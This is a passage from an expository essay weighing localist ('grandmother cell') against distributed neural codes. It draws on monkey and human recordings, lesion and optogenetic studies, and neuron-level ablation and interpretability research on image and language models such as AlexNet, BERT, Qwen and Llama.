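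The results would have counted against tuning to learned forms if altered versions had generally produced the largest responses, as an axis code predicts.

It was a weaker test of localism because nobody had said beforehand how many patterns a dedicated neuron could prefer. A neuron that responds to both members of a learned pair seems to help represent two entities if the entities are single patterns, but it may be dedicated to one entity if they are pairs. A localist who had chosen single patterns in advance would have to count these neurons as shared.

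Even extensive training with a set of shapes can produce monotonic tuning instead of peaks, meaning that a neuron's response keeps rising or keeps falling as the shape changes. Suzuki and Tanaka (2011), in *Development of monotonic neuronal tuning in the monkey inferotemporal cortex*, found that neurons developed this tuning in monkeys trained to notice fine differences among similar objects. Such tuning looks more like an axis code.

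The two results need not conflict. Sakai and colleagues' monkeys had to remember which patterns belonged together, while Suzuki and Tanaka's had to discriminate along a continuous range, where a neuron that measures position is useful. A localist could therefore restrict the theory to things that an animal has learned to identify individually. Popper's rule would allow this if the localist then predicted the result of an experiment in which one group of monkeys learned individual names for a set of shapes and another learned only to judge fine differences between them. Tuning should peak at the named shapes in the first group. If both groups developed only monotonic tuning, the restricted theory would have failed.

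### Recordings from a localist model of reading

Gubian, Davis, Adelman and Bowers tried another way of finding out what localism predicts, by recording from a model they knew to be localist. They used the Spatial Coding Model, which Davis published in 2010 to explain how people recognise printed words. It has a separate unit for each of about 30,000 words. According to Bowers, when the model's settings allowed it to identify words correctly, each unit responded above its resting level to about 50 words. The unit for DOG, for example, responded most strongly to DOG but also to LOG, FOG and JOG.

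Bowers compared this figure with Waydo and colleagues' estimate that a neuron in the human medial temporal lobe responds to between 50 and 150 things. Many researchers had taken that estimate as evidence against grandmother cells. If a unit dedicated to one word responds to 50 words, then responding to 50 things doesn't by itself show that a neuron is not dedicated to one of them. This is a useful correction, and it lets localists predict how many other things a dedicated neuron will respond to, instead of claiming only that there will be some.

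The match is less close than it looks from the two numbers. Fifty words out of 30,000 is 0.17 percent, while Waydo and colleagues' average estimate was 0.54 percent, so for the same total, the neurons responded to about three times as many things as the model's units did. The criteria for a response also differed, since any activity above the resting level counted in the model, whereas Waydo and colleagues used a strict threshold.

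The estimate from the brain was published in 2006, eleven years before the comparison, so the result was not an advance prediction. But the need to recognise words did restrict the model's settings. If every setting that worked had produced units responding to thousands of words, or to only one, the comparison would have counted against Bowers. A distributed model that recognised words equally well might also have produced units responding to about 50 words each. Without testing such a model, we can say that the result makes localism more plausible, but not that it favours localism over a distributed code.

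The model's prediction about which second responses should occur is harder to meet. The DOG unit responds to words spelled like DOG and has no special tendency to respond to CAT or LEASH, but many neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond to things that the patient associates with one another. A localist can add connections between the units for associated things, but must then say how strongly those units activate one another before counting the responses.

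Localists could do this with written names, because some of these neurons respond to a name as well as a face. Before a recording, they could set the strength of the spelling connections from people's reading errors and that of the associations from the patient's ratings. For a neuron that responds to the words "Halle Berry", they could then predict the responses to "Hallo Berry", to the names of her co-stars and to a hundred unrelated names. If they predicted that the unrelated names would activate the neuron less than her own, but those names activated it just as strongly, they could not call it a Halle Berry neuron.

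## Removing or stimulating neurons

A recording shows what makes a neuron respond. To learn what effect the response has, researchers have to remove the neuron or stimulate it and see what changes. If a neuron codes for Jennifer Aniston in Bowers's sense, losing it and all its copies should leave a person unable to recognise her, and stimulating them should make the person think of her.

### Three wirings for a grandmother cell

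Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that some neurons may respond only to a person's grandmother, but doubt that these neurons help the person recognise her. They imagine a machine that takes measurements such as a customer's weight and blood sugar, then serves pie, salad, noodles or steak. A light on the machine turns red for pie and green for salad. The colour shows which food is coming, but unplugging the light wouldn't change which food the machine serves.

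Thomas and French describe three possible wirings. In each, a large distributed population responds to the grandmother's features and activates a few dedicated neurons. The wirings differ in what drives the output neurons, which produce a response such as "Hi, Grandma". They discuss only damage, but their diagrams also imply what stimulation would do.

| Wiring | What drives the output neurons | Effect of removing the dedicated neurons | Effect of stimulating them |
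|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | The distributed population | None | None |
| Bottleneck | Almost entirely the dedicated neurons | The person no longer recognises grandmother, but recognises everyone else | The person responds as if grandmother were there |
| One contributor among many | Both | Little or none | Weak or none |

Thomas and French think the last wiring is the most likely. Bowers's localism requires something close to the bottleneck, because a dead-end neuron does not affect identification.

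Removing neurons that contribute to recognition may impair it only when recognition is already difficult. Suppose a person recognises their grandmother when an output neuron fires, which happens when its input reaches 10. If a clear view of her supplies 12 from the distributed population and 4 from the dedicated neurons, the person can still recognise her without the dedicated neurons. In poor light, the distributed population might supply only 8. The dedicated neurons would then raise the total to 12, and removing them would prevent recognition.

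Removing the distributed population prevents recognition in all three wirings, because the dedicated neurons get their input from it too. Damaging broadly tuned neurons therefore can't show which wiring is present.

### Sorting trees from other things

Thomas and French's main evidence comes from monkeys that learned to tell about 200 pictures of trees from about 200 pictures of other things, including flowers and ferns. Vogels recorded from 219 neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Thomas, Van Hulle and Vogels then used a Kohonen network, a program that groups similar patterns of activity, to work out from the recordings whether a monkey had seen a tree. The network was right 83 percent of the time.

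When they left out the 57 neurons that responded only to trees or only to other things, the program did not do significantly worse. But when they left out 49 neurons that responded to both but preferred one, it did much worse. Thomas and French explain that each selective neuron responded to too few pictures. On an index of the share of pictures a neuron responds to, the selective neurons averaged 0.15, compared with 0.37 for all 219.

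None of the selective neurons responded to every picture in its preferred category. A unit dedicated to trees should respond to trees in general, so the 57 neurons may not have included any that a localist would call a tree neuron. *Cortical mechanisms of sensory learning and object recognition* describes a similar pattern in this part of the brain, where neurons distinguish a category by responding more strongly to many of its members, though not equally to all of them.

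Leaving a neuron out of an analysis is also different from removing it from a brain. The monkeys had all their neurons during the recordings. The dedicated units in Page's simulation were a bottleneck, but Thomas and French's method would make them look irrelevant, because the decoder could identify each photograph without its dedicated unit.

The tree result shows that broadly tuned neurons carry enough information for the task. A brain could therefore sort trees without a bottleneck, but whether it does depends on which neurons provide input to its later stages.

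### A distributed source and a local reader

Edwards (2016), in *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input*, argues that much of the dispute comes from using "representation" for two different things, the distributed pattern of firing across many sending neurons and the local pattern of signals arriving at a single receiving neuron. In the reading model, for example, the units for the four letters are together the source of TIME, and the unit for "time" receives input from all four.

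Edwards argues that a pattern over a thousand neurons can represent grandmother to the rest of the brain only if their signals converge on at least one neuron. Many neurons may each receive all of these signals, so the brain would contain many local representations spread over a wide area. Edwards compares this to a newspaper. Copies may be all over a city, but each reader needs one with all the words, because a crowd in which each person received one word could not understand the news.

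This explains how a representation can be both distributed and local, but it doesn't establish localism. A neuron that receives grandmother's whole pattern may also fire for fifty other people, and Edwards treats the existence of perfectly selective neurons as a separate question. The newspaper comparison also holds only if one reader must have the whole story. But saying "Grandma" takes many motor neurons, and each could respond correctly to a different part of the pattern without any neuron receiving all of it.

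### What patients lose

Thomas and French also draw on evidence from patients with brain damage. If recognising a person or thing depended on a few dedicated neurons, some patients should lose the ability to recognise just that one and still recognise everything else. They cite a 2003 review by Capitani and colleagues of 79 patients who had lost knowledge of particular categories. Most had trouble with living things, sometimes more with fruit and vegetables than with animals, and a small minority had trouble with man-made objects. None had lost knowledge of just one familiar thing. People with prosopagnosia, an inability to recognise faces, likewise have trouble with faces in general.

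According to Gross, Konorski thought that gnostic neurons were grouped into fields for categories such as faces and places, and predicted that destroying a field would impair recognition of its whole category. Losing a category is therefore about as likely under Konorski's localism as under a distributed code with specialised regions.

The size of the damage matters too. Human cortex contains very roughly 25,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, so a thousand neurons dedicated to grandmother would fill about 0.04 cubic millimetres if packed together. A stroke that destroyed a cubic centimetre would kill about 25 million neurons, more than the 10 million needed to dedicate a thousand neurons to each of 10,000 familiar things.

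If the copies were scattered, even a small lesion wouldn't stop a patient from recognising one person while sparing recognition of everyone else. Suppose a thousand neurons represent each person, and recognising that person requires at least half of them. Random damage to 40 percent of the region would leave about 600 neurons for each person, so the patient would still recognise everyone, whereas damage to 60 percent would leave about 400, too few to recognise anyone.

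Thomas and French reply that neurons with similar preferences usually lie close together, often in the same column of cortex. They argue that Alzheimer's disease, which begins with small areas of damage, should sometimes destroy the column that represents a patient's grandmother and leave the others intact. This is a fair challenge to localists who put all the copies in one place. But neighbouring neurons with similar preferences may stand for similar people, so the damage could affect several of them. A doctor might also miss the loss of one unimportant thing, since a test of 100 of the 10,000 things a patient knows has only a 1 percent chance of including it. The family would probably notice, though, if the patient no longer recognised a grandmother.

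Because of this redundancy, most evidence from natural brain damage can't refute localism. Localism can still be tested if localists specify how many copies there are and where. Researchers can then predict how much damage should stop a patient from recognizing one person, and which other people the patient should also stop recognizing.

Removing every neuron that responded to Portnoy's mother, as the surgeon did in Lettvin's story, would not prove localism. Suppose each neuron in a distributed code responds independently to 0.54 percent of things, the average that Waydo and colleagues estimated. The operation would remove all the neurons that respond to his mother but only about 0.54 percent of those that respond to any unrelated person. Portnoy would forget his mother and remember everyone else, just as he would with a localist code.

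Neurons that respond to two people would provide a better test. Suppose researchers could silence all the neurons that fire strongly to Aniston and less strongly to Lisa Kudrow. If these neurons are dedicated to Aniston, the patient should have trouble recognising Aniston but not Kudrow. If they help represent both women, the patient should have trouble recognising Kudrow too. The researchers would need to use difficult pictures, since other neurons might be enough to recognise easy ones.

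### Making chosen neurons fire

Nobody could ethically silence neurons in this way in patients, but researchers have stimulated single neurons and small groups in animals. In 2008, Houweling and Brecht trained rats to respond to a weak electrical current in the part of the cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. They then made single neurons there fire short bursts, which caused a response in about 5 percent of trials on average. In 2020, Dalgleish and colleagues used light to activate chosen neurons in the same area in mice. The mice needed about 14 active neurons to notice anything, and their performance levelled off at about 37.

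These experiments show that a very small number of neurons can affect behaviour, but they don't show what any neuron represents, because the animals only had to report noticing something.

In 2019, Carrillo-Reid and colleagues worked with mice that had learned to lick when they saw a particular striped pattern. Activating two well-chosen neurons in the visual cortex could make the mice lick with no pattern on the screen. The two neurons had this effect by activating the larger group that normally responded to the stripes. Stimulating part of a distributed pattern of activity can bring back the whole, so a large effect from a few neurons is possible under either a localist or a distributed code.

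In 2020, Robinson and colleagues found that some place cells, the type of neuron discussed earlier, fired where a mouse expected a reward on a virtual track. Stimulating a small group of these cells while the mouse was elsewhere made it more likely to lick for the reward. The cells evidently influence behavior, but the experiment didn't test whether they also helped represent places on other tracks.

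Shin, Adesnik and colleagues reported in 2025 that some neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to an illusory bar, one that seems to join separate shapes, but not to the shapes themselves. When the researchers stimulated these neurons without showing the mice a picture, the surrounding cortex reproduced the activity that the illusory bar normally causes. The selective neurons therefore influence others, although the experiment did not measure what the mice perceived.

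### Removing units from artificial networks

In artificial networks, researchers can set the activity of any unit to zero, or to its average, and run the network again. They call this ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used it to ask whether selective units matter more than others in networks that classify images. They measured a unit's selectivity as

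(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / (*μ*₁ + *μ*₂),

where *μ*₁ is its average activity for its preferred class and *μ*₂ its average for all the other classes. A unit that responds to only one class scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much removing it harmed a network. The correlation between selectivity and harm was only 0.095 in a network that classified handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in another network, trained on small photographs, so removing the more selective units tended to do less harm. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even make networks worse.

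Some studies that removed units measured the damage to performance over all classes together, which is a bad way to look for units dedicated to one class. If a network sorts pictures into 365 kinds of place and its accuracy on one kind falls by 50 percentage points, its overall accuracy falls by only about 0.14 points (50/365). Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 23 percent on youth hostels and 15 percent on bedrooms.

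The bed unit resembles the reading model's unit for an initial T. It may be dedicated to beds, but it helps the network recognise at least two kinds of room, so the code for rooms is distributed.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed larger groups from a layer of 512 units. When they removed the 20 units most important for ski resorts, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places fell from 81.4 to 53.5 percent (chance is 50), but its accuracy over all 365 classes barely changed. The four most important of these units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees rather than ski resorts as a whole. The researchers found a similar effect for the other classes, each with its own top 20. These lists have 365 × 20 = 7,300 places for only 512 units, so the average unit was in the top 20 for about 14 classes.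 A network can therefore lose almost all its ability to recognize a class even when it has no units dedicated to that class.

Bau and colleagues also turned units on in a network that generates pictures. Activating 20 door units added a door to a building but not to a tree or the sky, so the effect of these units depended on activity in the rest of the network.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, warned that removing single units can be misleading, because other units may duplicate a unit's function and hide its role. They instead trained networks with a penalty for selectivity. One network's average selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 percent. Selective units inside these networks were therefore largely unnecessary. But the penalty did not apply to the output layer, which has one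 unit for each class, so the networks still ended in a localist layer, as Page's theory allows.

Copies can also affect how performance falls as units are removed. Morcos and colleagues trained networks with dropout, which randomly switches off a fraction of the units at each training step. Networks that had memorised random labels lost little accuracy when the researchers removed up to that fraction of units, but beyond it they got worse much faster than networks that had learned real classes. The researchers had predicted this because they expected training to produce just enough copies to survive dropout. A localist could similarly predict how many neurons a brain can lose before recognition of one person collapses.

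In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) applied ablation to six large language models, using 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They compared pairs of problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in its activity between the two problems by an estimate of how strongly that activity affected the answer. This picks out neurons by their likely effects instead of their responses.

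The researchers then replaced the activity of the top 0.1 percent of neurons for one task with their activity on the other version of each problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 percent on tasks in other domains. As in the patients, the damage affected a whole domain. This is good evidence of specialised groups of neurons, but it doesn't show whether any neuron in them is dedicated to one thing.

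Some damage may go unnoticed because the rest of a network compensates for it. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) reports that later layers can recover from disruption to neurons in early layers. Removing a unit may therefore seem to have no effect, even if the unit normally contributes to an answer.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, came closest to the test proposed above for Aniston and Kudrow, using words with two meanings, such as "bank". In the language model GPT-2, they compared neurons that responded much more to one meaning with neurons that responded about equally to both. They replaced the activity of 142 neurons at a time with its average and measured perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting text.

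| Neurons removed | Change in perplexity, first meaning | Change in perplexity, second meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for the first meaning | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for the second meaning | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Similar response to both | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result for the second meaning is more convincing. For the first meaning, removing random neurons changed perplexity by 0.64, slightly more than removing the selective neurons did. In models with up to 345 million parameters, removing selective neurons altered the output three to five times as much as removing the other groups, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models with 12 to 13 billion.

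The neurons that responded to both meanings seem to have contributed little to either. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that these neurons mostly represent the written word, which both meanings share. If so, a neuron can respond equally to two things without helping to tell them apart. But the researchers could identify the word about equally well from every group of neurons, so removing one group would leave many others that carry the same information. Removing larger and larger groups would show whether the neurons that respond to both meanings contribute little or whether other neurons were compensating for their loss.

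## Artificial networks in which every unit can be recorded

Researchers who record from a brain reach a tiny fraction of its neurons and have time to show perhaps a hundred pictures. In an artificial network, they can record every unit's response to more than a million pictures, which comes close to the complete table of responses described earlier. Even with these data, researchers still disagree about which artificial networks use localist codes, because they have to decide which inputs to try, which things a unit might stand for, and how to draw one conclusion from thousands of responses.

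### Networks that hold several words at once

In 2006, Botvinick and Plaut showed that recurrent networks could perform short-term memory tasks much as people do. In a recurrent network, activity at each step feeds into the next, so the network can retain earlier words while receiving new ones. Botvinick and Plaut believed their networks held several words at once as overlapping distributed patterns. Localists had reason to doubt this because simultaneous patterns can blend, as when Ann's and Bob's patterns added up to Carol's. This problem is known as the superposition catastrophe, but "blending of simultaneous patterns" is a clearer name because researchers who study artificial networks also use "superposition" to mean representing more features than there are units.

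In 2014, Bowers, Vankov, Damian and Davis adapted these networks and recorded from their hidden units, which lie between the input and the output. They trained some networks to recall a series of words, which required keeping several words active together, and others on one word or letter at a time, so that nothing could blend. The first group learned units that responded more to one word or letter than to anything else in the training set. In one network, one of the 200 hidden units responded selectively to "cot". The second group learned no such units. The codes also became more selective as blending became a more serious problem.

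In a 2016 follow-up, the networks could recall lists of new words only if they had learned localist units. Those units presumably stood for letters, since a network can't have learned a unit for a word it wasn't trained on. The result challenges defenders of distributed codes, who usually claim that generalisation is an advantage of those codes.

The comparison condition makes this good evidence that blending can push a network towards localist units, but other things can too. In 2017, Vankov and Bowers trained a network on one face at a time, with several images of each person, and 16 of its 500 hidden units came to fire selectively to one person's face. Networks that learned to turn random patterns into other random patterns used distributed codes. Bowers did not know whether the difference came from the images themselves or from having several images per person.

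A unit that responded only to "cot" in testing might also respond to an untested word, which is also the standard objection to the Jennifer Aniston neuron. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, dealt with this problem by using a set of inputs small enough to test in full. Their standard set had 500 strings of ones and zeros, each 500 digits long, in ten classes. All the strings in a class shared a block of ones, and the other digits were partly random. The researchers counted a hidden unit as a local code if its responses to one class did not overlap with its responses to the other nine.

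Usually, 0 to 10 percent of the hidden units passed. The number fell as the researchers corrupted the shared blocks, and reached zero when they switched off about 40 percent of each block. Very few units passed when the output layer had one dedicated unit per class. With heavy dropout, the average number of local codes rose from 18 to 74. Gale and colleagues suggest that dedicated units with spare copies protect against this kind of noise. But at 20 percent dropout, a more common setting, the average fell slightly to 16, so the protection seems to matter only under extreme conditions.

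Even this test was complete only for a chosen list of 500 strings, out of 2⁵⁰⁰ possible strings of that length. The researchers acknowledged that someone has to decide which inputs a network can reasonably be expected to tell apart.

### Measures that disagree about the same unit

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) studied AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They recorded the responses of 5,210 hidden units to the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly, and applied several measures of selectivity to each unit.

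An invented example with 12 photographs, four of them of butterflies, shows how these measures work. The numbers are the activity of two units.

| | Four butterflies | Eight other things |
|---|---|---|
| **Unit A** | 10, 9, 9, 8 | 7, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 2 |
| **Unit B** | 10, 9, 1, 0 | 8, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

*Precision* is the share of a unit's strongest responses that belong to one category. If we take the two strongest, both units score 1. *Class-mean selectivity*, the measure from Morcos and colleagues' ablation experiments, compares a unit's average response to the category with its average response to everything else. Unit A scores (9 − 5)/(9 + 5) = 0.29, and unit B scores (5 − 1)/(5 + 1) = 0.67.

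*Recall at perfect precision* is the share of a category's members that activate the unit more than anything outside the category does. Unit A scores 1, because its responses to all four butterflies are above 7, its strongest response to anything else. Unit B scores 0.5, because its responses to only two of the four are above 8, its strongest response to anything else.

*Informedness* is the share of a category's members that activate a unit above a threshold, minus the share of everything else that does, using the threshold that maximizes the difference. Unit A again scores 1. Unit B's best threshold is just below 1. Three of the four butterflies and one of the eight other things activate it above that level, so it scores 0.75 − 0.125 ≈ 0.63.

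So unit B is more than twice as selective as unit A by class means, although A could detect butterflies without error and B could not. Unit A is the kind Page has in mind. An experimenter who counted responses would find that it responds to everything.

The disagreement was just as large in AlexNet. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units tested had a class-mean selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9 for their 60 strongest responses. No unit in any of the three layers met the strict localist standard, a recall of 1 at perfect precision. The highest score was 0.08, for a unit that seemed to prefer monarch butterflies. At least one photograph of something else activated this unit more strongly than 92 percent of the monarch photographs did.

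Another monarch unit had a precision of 0.98, because 59 of its 60 strongest responses were to monarchs. An earlier study by Zhou and colleagues had required a precision of 0.75 for an "object detector". But those 59 monarchs were 5 percent of the 1,241 in the photographs, and 72 monarchs did not activate the unit at all. At the threshold that maximised the unit's informedness, about 99 percent of the photographs that activated it above the threshold showed something else.

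That last figure makes the unit look less selective than it is, because only one photograph in 581 showed a monarch. The unit's informedness was 0.82, a score it could reach by responding to 94 percent of the monarchs and 12 percent of everything else, which would give about 1,170 hits and 86,000 false alarms. At those rates, if half the photographs had shown monarchs, only 11 percent of the activations would have been false alarms. The unit is a poor monarch detector for AlexNet's mix of photographs, but it responds to something that monarchs have far more often than other things do.

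Researchers have also generated images that activate a unit as strongly as possible, then asked people what the images show. At least 80 percent of viewers thought the images contained an object for 59 percent of the output units, but for fewer than 5 percent of the hidden units. One unit's images looked like dogs, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but on average it responded most strongly to computer monitors.

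Recall at perfect precision comes closest to Bowers's threshold rule and is less suitable for Page's competition between units. Suppose a sharp photograph of a retriever drives a butterfly unit to 8 and a retriever unit to 12, while a blurred photograph of a butterfly drives the butterfly unit to 5 and every other unit to 3. The correct unit wins the competition both times, even though the butterfly unit responds more to the retriever than to the butterfly. To test a localist code that is read out by competition, researchers have to compare how different units respond to the same photograph, as well as how each unit responds across photographs.

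Gale and colleagues think AlexNet lacks localist hidden units because it identifies only one image at a time, so the activation patterns for different images never blend. The 2018 experiments suggest another reason, which is that AlexNet already has a dedicated output unit for each category. Training a version with distributed outputs on single images would help distinguish the two explanations.

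### How long the list of concepts is

How selective a unit looks also depends on the list of concepts it is tested against. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) describes a search for single-concept neurons in TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. Knauer and Rodner gave it hospital records with four tasks, such as predicting which emergency patients would need intensive care. Their concepts were diagnostic codes, such as those for transport accidents or birth defects.

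They first measured how much information each neuron's activity carried about each code. A neuron's *surprisal* for a code is −log *p*, where *p* is the fraction of neurons that carry at least as much information about that code. Its *selectivity* for the code is this surprisal divided by the sum of its surprisals for all codes.

Surprisal alone is weak evidence of dedication. One of the 2,304 neurons must rank first for any given code, and it gets the maximum surprisal, log 2,304 = 7.74, however weak the relation. The same problem arose with the random code described earlier, in which everything was some unit's favourite. In one task, the neuron Knauer and Rodner picked out had the maximum surprisal but a selectivity of only 0.30, no better than chance after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

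They point out that selectivity depends on how many codes are on the list. If a neuron has a surprisal of 6 for one code and 1 for every other, its selectivity is 6/10 = 0.60 with five codes on the list but 6/26 = 0.23 with 21, even though the neuron is the same.

The highest selectivity Knauer and Rodner found was 0.73, for malformations present from birth. The best neurons' selectivity was statistically significant in two of the four tasks. They conclude that moderately selective neurons can emerge in such networks, but report finding no grandmother cells. That summary is reasonable, but the study is a weak test of localism because TabPFN's developers trained it on artificial tables, so diagnoses were not familiar things in the sense that localists require.

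### Neurons whose meaning depends on the dataset

Language models are a better place to look for familiar things, because they learn from enormous amounts of text. They also show how misleading a narrow set of inputs can be. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) examined neurons in the final layer of BERT, a language model from Google. A common way to interpret a neuron is to list the sentences that activate it most and look for what they have in common. When the sentences came from one dataset, a neuron often seemed to stand for one simple concept, but when they came from another, the same neuron seemed to stand for something else. According to a survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. That average should be one if neurons kept the same meaning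 in every dataset, and four if their meaning changed each time.

For example, a hypothetical neuron's activity might rise with both the number of dates and the number of sporting terms in a sentence. It would look like a date neuron in a collection of history articles, where it would respond most strongly to sentences full of dates, and like a sport neuron in a collection of undated match reports. Each description would predict the neuron's strongest responses within one dataset but would be wrong as an account of the neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish concepts that a neuron tracks within one dataset from those it tracks everywhere, and advise researchers to test several datasets.

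A hospital session with ninety pictures of celebrities and landmarks also uses a single dataset, so it could mislead researchers in the same way about what a neuron represents.

### The claim that most neurons have one job

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that neurons in modern networks are far easier to understand than most researchers think. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

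A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. Neurons in these models can have negative activity, unlike neurons in a brain, which cannot fire fewer than zero spikes. A neuron that was positive for ships and negative for recipes would count as two poles that each respond to one thing, rather than as one neuron that responds to two unrelated things. Separating the signs is sensible if they affect the rest of the network differently, but it means that the 90 percent figure isn't directly comparable with counts of brain neurons that respond to one thing.

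The threshold for counting a response also affects how selective a neuron appears. One neuron responds strongly to text about the *Titanic*, and weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. It seems to represent a single ship if only strong responses count, but a whole period of technology if weak ones are included. Cammarata says that the percentage depends on this threshold and on what counts as one thing, and offers it only as a rough guide. About 97 percent of the strong responses in the small samples that Cammarata examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures.

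A 2023 project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and standard for interpretability have all changed since, so the networks alone can't explain the rise to 90 percent.

Cammarata thinks most apparently unrelated responses come from neurons that extend their role step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step is understandable, but the first and last inputs seem to have little in common without the step between them. Explaining responses this way carries the same risk as explaining a brain neuron's second response after observing it, because an ingenious observer can find a chain between almost any two things. To test such explanations fairly, researchers could show people pairs of inputs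 from the same neuron, mixed with unlabelled pairs from different neurons, and ask which pairs are related.

### Testing the claim, and its critics

A tidy description of a neuron can still be wrong. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. The title refers to a 2009 brain scan of a dead salmon, in which standard statistics found "responses" to photographs of people.

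Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) did test their descriptions in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, which examines another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They sorted each neuron's responses into "modes" according to which earlier neurons caused them and how later neurons used them. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used it to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95 percent accuracy.

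Random text is an easy comparison, though, because telling Colorado from a cookery article doesn't require knowing whether the neuron also responds to Utah or the Rocky Mountains. A description should also predict the response to similar topics, just as a claim about an Aniston neuron should predict the response to someone who looks like her. The other tests were harder. The descriptions let the researchers write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Simulating a neuron's strong responses from its description also undid 73 percent of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

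Tigges and colleagues justify concentrating on strong responses with another experiment. Their model contains many small groups of neurons called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. When they kept only the strongest 7.8 percent of responses in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error rose by 2.9 percent. Weak responses therefore add little on average, though removing them could seriously damage rare abilities without changing the average much. They say that some neurons do have unrelated functions, and that whether a neuron counts as one of these can depend on what counts as one concept. Earlier in 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues had independently found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that describing a model's activity in terms of neurons is as sparse as describing it in terms of the artificial features that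 many researchers had used instead.

A critic who writes as inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 open models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) points out that Goodfire's model also has a shared expert, which is always on and which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. When the shared expert's neurons are included, the rule used by Tigges and colleagues keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed to stay within the same 2.9 percent fell from 37.9 percent to 21.5 percent, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

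Both trends are real, but neither can distinguish the two codes, for the same reason that sparseness could not distinguish them in the brain. The rise in number still makes it harder to understand a large model one neuron at a time, even if each neuron has a clear description.

inneratom-ai also found that expert neurons can look selective because of the router. If a router sends one expert mostly tokens about law, its neurons will respond only to legal text, however broadly they would respond to other things. In two models, sorting the tokens into similar groups by another method made the neurons look almost as selective as the router did. The critic had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, or a planned test of the 90 percent claim. Full access to a network thus doesn't remove the sampling problem if the network itself selects what each neuron receives.

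Another critic, testingthewaters (2026), asked in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* which texts Goodfire had used, and proposed testing neurons on nonsense, on prompts designed to make a model misbehave, and on new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The results from BERT make this a reasonable request. A description that still predicts a neuron's responses to such texts is much less likely to be true of only one kind of writing.

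### What a neuron adds to the output

All these measures start from what makes a neuron respond. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for a research programme at Anthropic, instead examines what a neuron contributes to a model's output, which is closer to what localists mean by "codes for".

In most current language models, each neuron has a fixed list of numbers, *w*. A neuron with activity *a* adds *a* × *w* to the running total that later layers read, as *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* explains. The input determines the size and sign of *a* but never changes *w*. To find out what *w* means, the paper used a method called the J-lens, which estimates how a small change in the running total would alter the words the model produces.

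One neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responded to a question about a program for cracking passwords and to a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron pushed the model towards the word "John". An automatic description of what activated the neuron did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure would miss a neuron that contributed unrelated concepts at different times, for example by adding *w* in one case and subtracting it in another. It is also a percentage of cases, not of neurons, so it can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90 percent. Finally, it relies on the J-lens, which can be noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some of the text positions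 in the lens's average corrupt the result. Such noise could hide a second concept or create a false one.

Even so, the example shows why a neuron with two responses that look unrelated may still have one role. The neuron resembles the reading model's unit for an initial T. It may be dedicated to the name "John" but shared among facts, because it helps the model recall at least two that have nothing else in common.

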